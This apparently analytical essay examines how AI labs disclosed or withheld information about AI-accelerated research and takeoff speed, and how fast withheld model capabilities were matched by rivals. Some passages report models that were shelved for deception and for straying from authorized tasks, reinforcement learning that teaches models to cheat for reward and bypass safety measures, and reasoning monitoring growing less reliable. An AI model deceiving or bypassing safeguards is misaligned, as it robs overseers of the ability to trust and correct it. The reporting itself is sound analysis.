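In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that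 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Fear of helping rivals can't explain why Anthropic left its own uncertainty out of the public report, because no competitor could build a better model from the number 1.97. Outsiders needed that information to judge whether a takeoff might be starting.

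In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in its registration statement for going public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on an expectation, so it could declare the threshold met without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace. Five days earlier, METR had judged that overall progress probably had doubled.

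Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the risk regardless of takeoff speed. The disclosure may also have attracted investors, because a company whose products help it build better products sounds valuable.

### OpenAI publishes its perplexity figures

On 6 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two posts about the pace of its research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. One described the work its AI agents do. Fortune (2026) reports that people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and that high-level planning made up very little of the work researchers gave the agents. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

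Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He gave no figures from those results. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward self-improving AI because this was the only way to stay at the frontier, although he doubted that greatly accelerating such research was right for the field as a whole. He did not think any laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

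He also wrote that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024 mainly to protect its ability to monitor that reasoning, and secondarily to prevent rivals from imitating it. Pachocki now finds that such monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. As monitoring becomes less useful, protecting it becomes a weaker reason for secrecy, and competition becomes a relatively larger one.

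On 22 November, OpenAI released figures it had previously kept private. The figures, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), measure how well its models predict text they did not see in training. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a log-perplexity of *L* is as uncertain as someone choosing among e^*L* equally likely tokens. The table's values are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

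| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's figures improved much faster in 2026 than before, and Pachocki thought a similar burst of advances could come as soon as 2027. He wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety standards. For example, they could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they pass certain tests.

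The present figures can't serve that purpose. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Developers would need a common set of texts to compare their models. Perplexity also misses some kinds of progress. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay above an agreed limit while its models became more dangerous.

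Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The figures reveal OpenAI's progress but not its methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted Kokotajlo's response, "More than Anthropic did!" In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI declined to reveal even GPT-4's size.

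### Published proofs and withheld attacks

Both companies have also shown what their unreleased models can do. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced them. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced using an unreleased research version of Claude.

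Mathematicians can check the proofs without having the models. But the proofs show rivals what is possible, and in 2023 Anthropic had been careful about demonstrating new abilities because it didn't want to speed up the field. That concern evidently no longer outweighed the value of the result or the publicity. Outsiders can also learn something about the companies' internal AI from the proofs, as Kokotajlo had wanted, though the proofs are poor evidence of how well it can do AI research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics but gave priority to automating AI research, including research on alignment.

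On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and saw no immediate threat.

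A method for breaking encryption could help criminals and spies right away, however long takeoff lasts. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it restricted Mythos Preview. The companies did disclose that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which is what defenders most needed to know. Organizations can switch to those standards without learning how the attacks work, and both companies moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027.

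### Models the companies considered unsafe

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

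That decision delayed a product. OpenAI's stated reason, that the model was deceptive, had nothing to do with how fast AI would improve, since a deceptive model is dangerous to its users at any takeoff speed. Delaying the release also doesn't stop OpenAI from using the model in its own research.

The employees who told Mills that some internal models were too hard to control partly blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests. This training makes models more capable but also teaches them to cheat for the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

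These accounts relate to takeoff indirectly. Mills's sources said that models' capabilities were outpacing people's ability to control them, and automated research could widen that gap. But a company would have the same reason to hold back a model it couldn't control even if it expected AI to stop improving next year.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Much of what outsiders know about internal models comes from employees. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

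The three reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported hearing that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share the wrong information or share it in the wrong way. Outsiders can't say which side has the better case without knowing what the information was. A company that feared a fast takeoff would have reason to guard its training methods, but also reason to make sure METR heard about a model's failures in safety tests.

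The dismissals may make other employees more hesitant to speak to evaluators, whichever side is right. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least settled some of these questions in advance. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted evidence.

### Do the omissions match a fear of takeoff?

The redactions from METR's assessment are justified because they protect information that could help another developer speed up. Anthropic gave the same reason for keeping such research private in 2023, long before it went public. The redactions also protect Anthropic's market position, so we can't tell from them which motive was stronger. The August risk report should have included the uncertainty it left out, because publishing it would have warned the public and given rivals almost no help.

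OpenAI's disclosure of perplexity figures is better evidence that beliefs about takeoff speed affected a decision. In 2016, Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, and it did come to share less about its methods. But as Pachocki came to expect recursive self-improvement, OpenAI disclosed more about its rate of progress. He named a danger that the disclosure might reduce and admitted that it would help competitors. It probably helped them only modestly, since knowing a rival's score is much less useful than knowing how to match it. OpenAI may also have hoped that a measure it chose would become the industry's standard.

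Internal use is the hardest to explain by fear of a fast takeoff, since a company guided by that fear would restrict its own researchers before its customers. Anthropic has partly done this with its two-week wait and the delay to its next training run. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior, but Pachocki described a research program aimed at the self-improvement he thought nobody was prepared for.

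## Has withholding kept capabilities from others?

Redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's report are useful only if they preserve a lead. We can check how long the lead lasted for four of OpenAI's best-known models, because what OpenAI withheld and when someone else matched each model are publicly known.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

By June 2019, Connor Leahy had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld in February along with its training data and code. Leahy, who later helped found EleutherAI and Conjecture, was then an undergraduate in Munich and had never worked with the type of network GPT-2 uses. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project took him about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google lent him the most expensive resource, a cluster of AI chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and he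 trained the model on it for about a week.

Leahy had to guess some of OpenAI's settings. He gave no test scores in that account, so it doesn't show that his model was as good as the original. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

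Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, did publish their replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model. It puts the computing cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google again provided the hardware. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. They released it between OpenAI's August and November releases, six to nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

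The Brown graduate students also built a substitute for the secret training data and gave it away. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. Withholding GPT-2 therefore did little to stop capable developers from replicating it. It kept the full model from everyone else for at least six months, but only because every group that could have published a copy chose to wait, and a single release would have made the model available to everyone.

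### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3's methods in May 2020 but withheld its weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. OpenAI had expected a lead of six months at best. Meta released an equally good open model, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

DeepMind published its work on Gopher in December 2021, a year after building the model. During that year, OpenAI could easily have believed it was still ahead. If every developer keeps its results private, none of them can tell whether it is ahead or by how much.

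For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the methods as well. Open developers still took less time to match it than they had taken to match GPT-3, which suggests that hiding the methods did not make a large difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up after about 14 months. TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 16 months. But more companies were trying by then, and they had more money, so they might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published its methods.

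### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published the weights and training method of its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten each open model's score on a common index. A closed model had first reached R1's score 130 days before R1's release, on the day of the o1 preview.

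DeepSeek may have taken longer to match the full o1, which OpenAI launched in December 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the updated R1 that DeepSeek released nearly six months later, in May 2025, has about the same score as the full o1.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, credits DeepSeek with turning to reasoning models extremely quickly, faster than many American companies. But a similar score doesn't make a model equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with open models of 2026 that can do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's products.

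| OpenAI model | Withheld at first | Matched by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Data, code, full weights | OpenGPT-2 (open) | 6–9 months |
| GPT-3 | Weights | Gopher (unreleased) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Weights | OPT-175B (open) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | Weights, methods | DeepSeek-V2 (open) | 14 months |
| o1 preview | Weights, methods, raw reasoning | R1 (open) | 4 months |

The delays don't grow as OpenAI withholds more. They start from each announcement, though, and OpenAI must have had the method behind o1 for some time before announcing the model in September 2024.

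### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI has also estimated how far the best open models trail the best closed ones in general. In November 2024, it compared test results and training compute for hundreds of models and put the gap at about a year. In October 2025, it instead used its Capabilities Index to measure how long open models took to match closed models' scores, ignoring differences too small to be statistically significant. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

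The two estimates cover much of the same period, so the change in method must explain a large part of the fall, and open models did not make up most of a year's gap in eleven months. For example, Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind closed models because none had reached its score until GPT-4o appeared in May 2024.

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open models lag the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since 1 January, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model had to have the strictly higher score. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of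 progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate.

More recent measurements fall on both sides of four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a difference of 5 points on 1 September, which is about four months at the same rate. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

These figures probably understate open models' lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

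The gap in hacking ability matters most for misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index and estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

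| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | General ability | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
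| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |

Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later, and presents this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate was about hacking, and October's figure is within his range.

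By October, six months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, no open model had matched it. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Mythos Preview scored 165 and the best open model 160, though some scores rest on only a few tests. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162, and OpenAI began selling access to it 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Open developers had not matched GPT-5.5 either, so something besides Anthropic's restriction was holding them back.

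### How capabilities spread

Other developers can learn what to build from a published paper, as Leahy complained they could from the GPT-3 paper. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that open-source tools and publicity about GPT-3's abilities had sped up the models' development.

Publicizing a result helps other developers even when the method stays secret, because they are more willing to spend money on an approach they know can work. When OpenAI previewed o1, for example, it kept its method secret but showed that training a model to reason at length worked. To prevent this, a developer would have to hide its results as well as its methods, which would mean not releasing the product.

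People who change jobs take their experience with them, even if they reveal no secrets. Anthropic's founders brought theirs from OpenAI. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which released an open-weight model in July 2026, according to Axios.

Weights can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. Anyone who obtains leaked weights can use the model without paying to train it. They don't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone, but Meta had already described its methods in a paper.

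Finally, a developer can train its model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The project cost less than $600, and the result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA had. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practice.

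Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek could hardly have copied o1's raw reasoning from the product, because OpenAI didn't show it to users. Hiding the reasoning kept the most useful text from imitators, but a company that sells access to a model has to show customers its answers, and rivals can learn from those even if the weights stay secret. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't expose its answers in this way.

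### Computing power as a barrier

Computing power limits what rivals can do with almost anything they learn. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies access to computing power as the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3. GPT-2 was easy to copy because Google gave the students who copied it the hardware, but nobody was giving away enough to train GPT-3.

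Developers that follow need much less computing power than those that go first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 took about one-twentieth as much computing power as GPT-4, and it scored only a point lower. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with roughly a tenth of the computing power, although the estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative.

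The cost of matching a model keeps falling after it first appears. Karpathy, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, falling by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier, or even more recent ones.

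Expensive hardware therefore delays rivals but doesn't stop them for long. It also makes it hard to tell how much of the delay secrecy caused. Open developers took 23 months to match GPT-3 even though OpenAI had published its methods. Part of any measured lead would exist without secrecy, so the gap between public models is the most delay that secrecy could have caused, and its actual effect was probably smaller.

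### For which takeoffs could secrecy matter?

The table shows the share of takeoff that the leader spends alone, calculated by dividing each of two measured leads by the length of takeoff. The shorter lead is three months, Raschka's latest figure. The longer is seven months, which is the top of the October range for hacking and also Epoch AI's figure for the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023.

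| Takeoff length | Share alone with a 3-month lead | Share alone with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 1 year | 25% | 58% |
| 3 years | 8% | 19% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |

If takeoff lasts less than three months, a leader with either lead finishes it before open developers begin. Secrecy could then decide the outcome, provided that secrecy is what keeps those developers behind. If takeoff lasts a year, secrecy could still give the leader a useful period for safety work. If it lasts three years or more, open developers are also in takeoff for most of that time, whatever the leader hides.

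These leads are over open developers, and the leading companies are much closer to each other. When Mantell and Stewart compared the leading models in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's general index and Google was 3 points behind, or about two and a half months at the usual rate of progress. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a measurable lead over the other for secrecy to protect, at least in public models. Secrecy could still help whichever of them made the next important discovery.

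All these figures could understate the leader's position because the strongest systems may not be public, as Epoch AI and Raschka both warn. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and open models are three months behind the public one, the company's real lead is seven months, unless open developers also have better unreleased models. Open developers had still not matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, nearly eight months after Anthropic's staff began using it widely on 24 February.

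A lead of the same length is also worth more when progress is faster. Mowshowitz wrote in July that open models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now." At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, an open developer four months behind trails by as much progress as used to take eight months.
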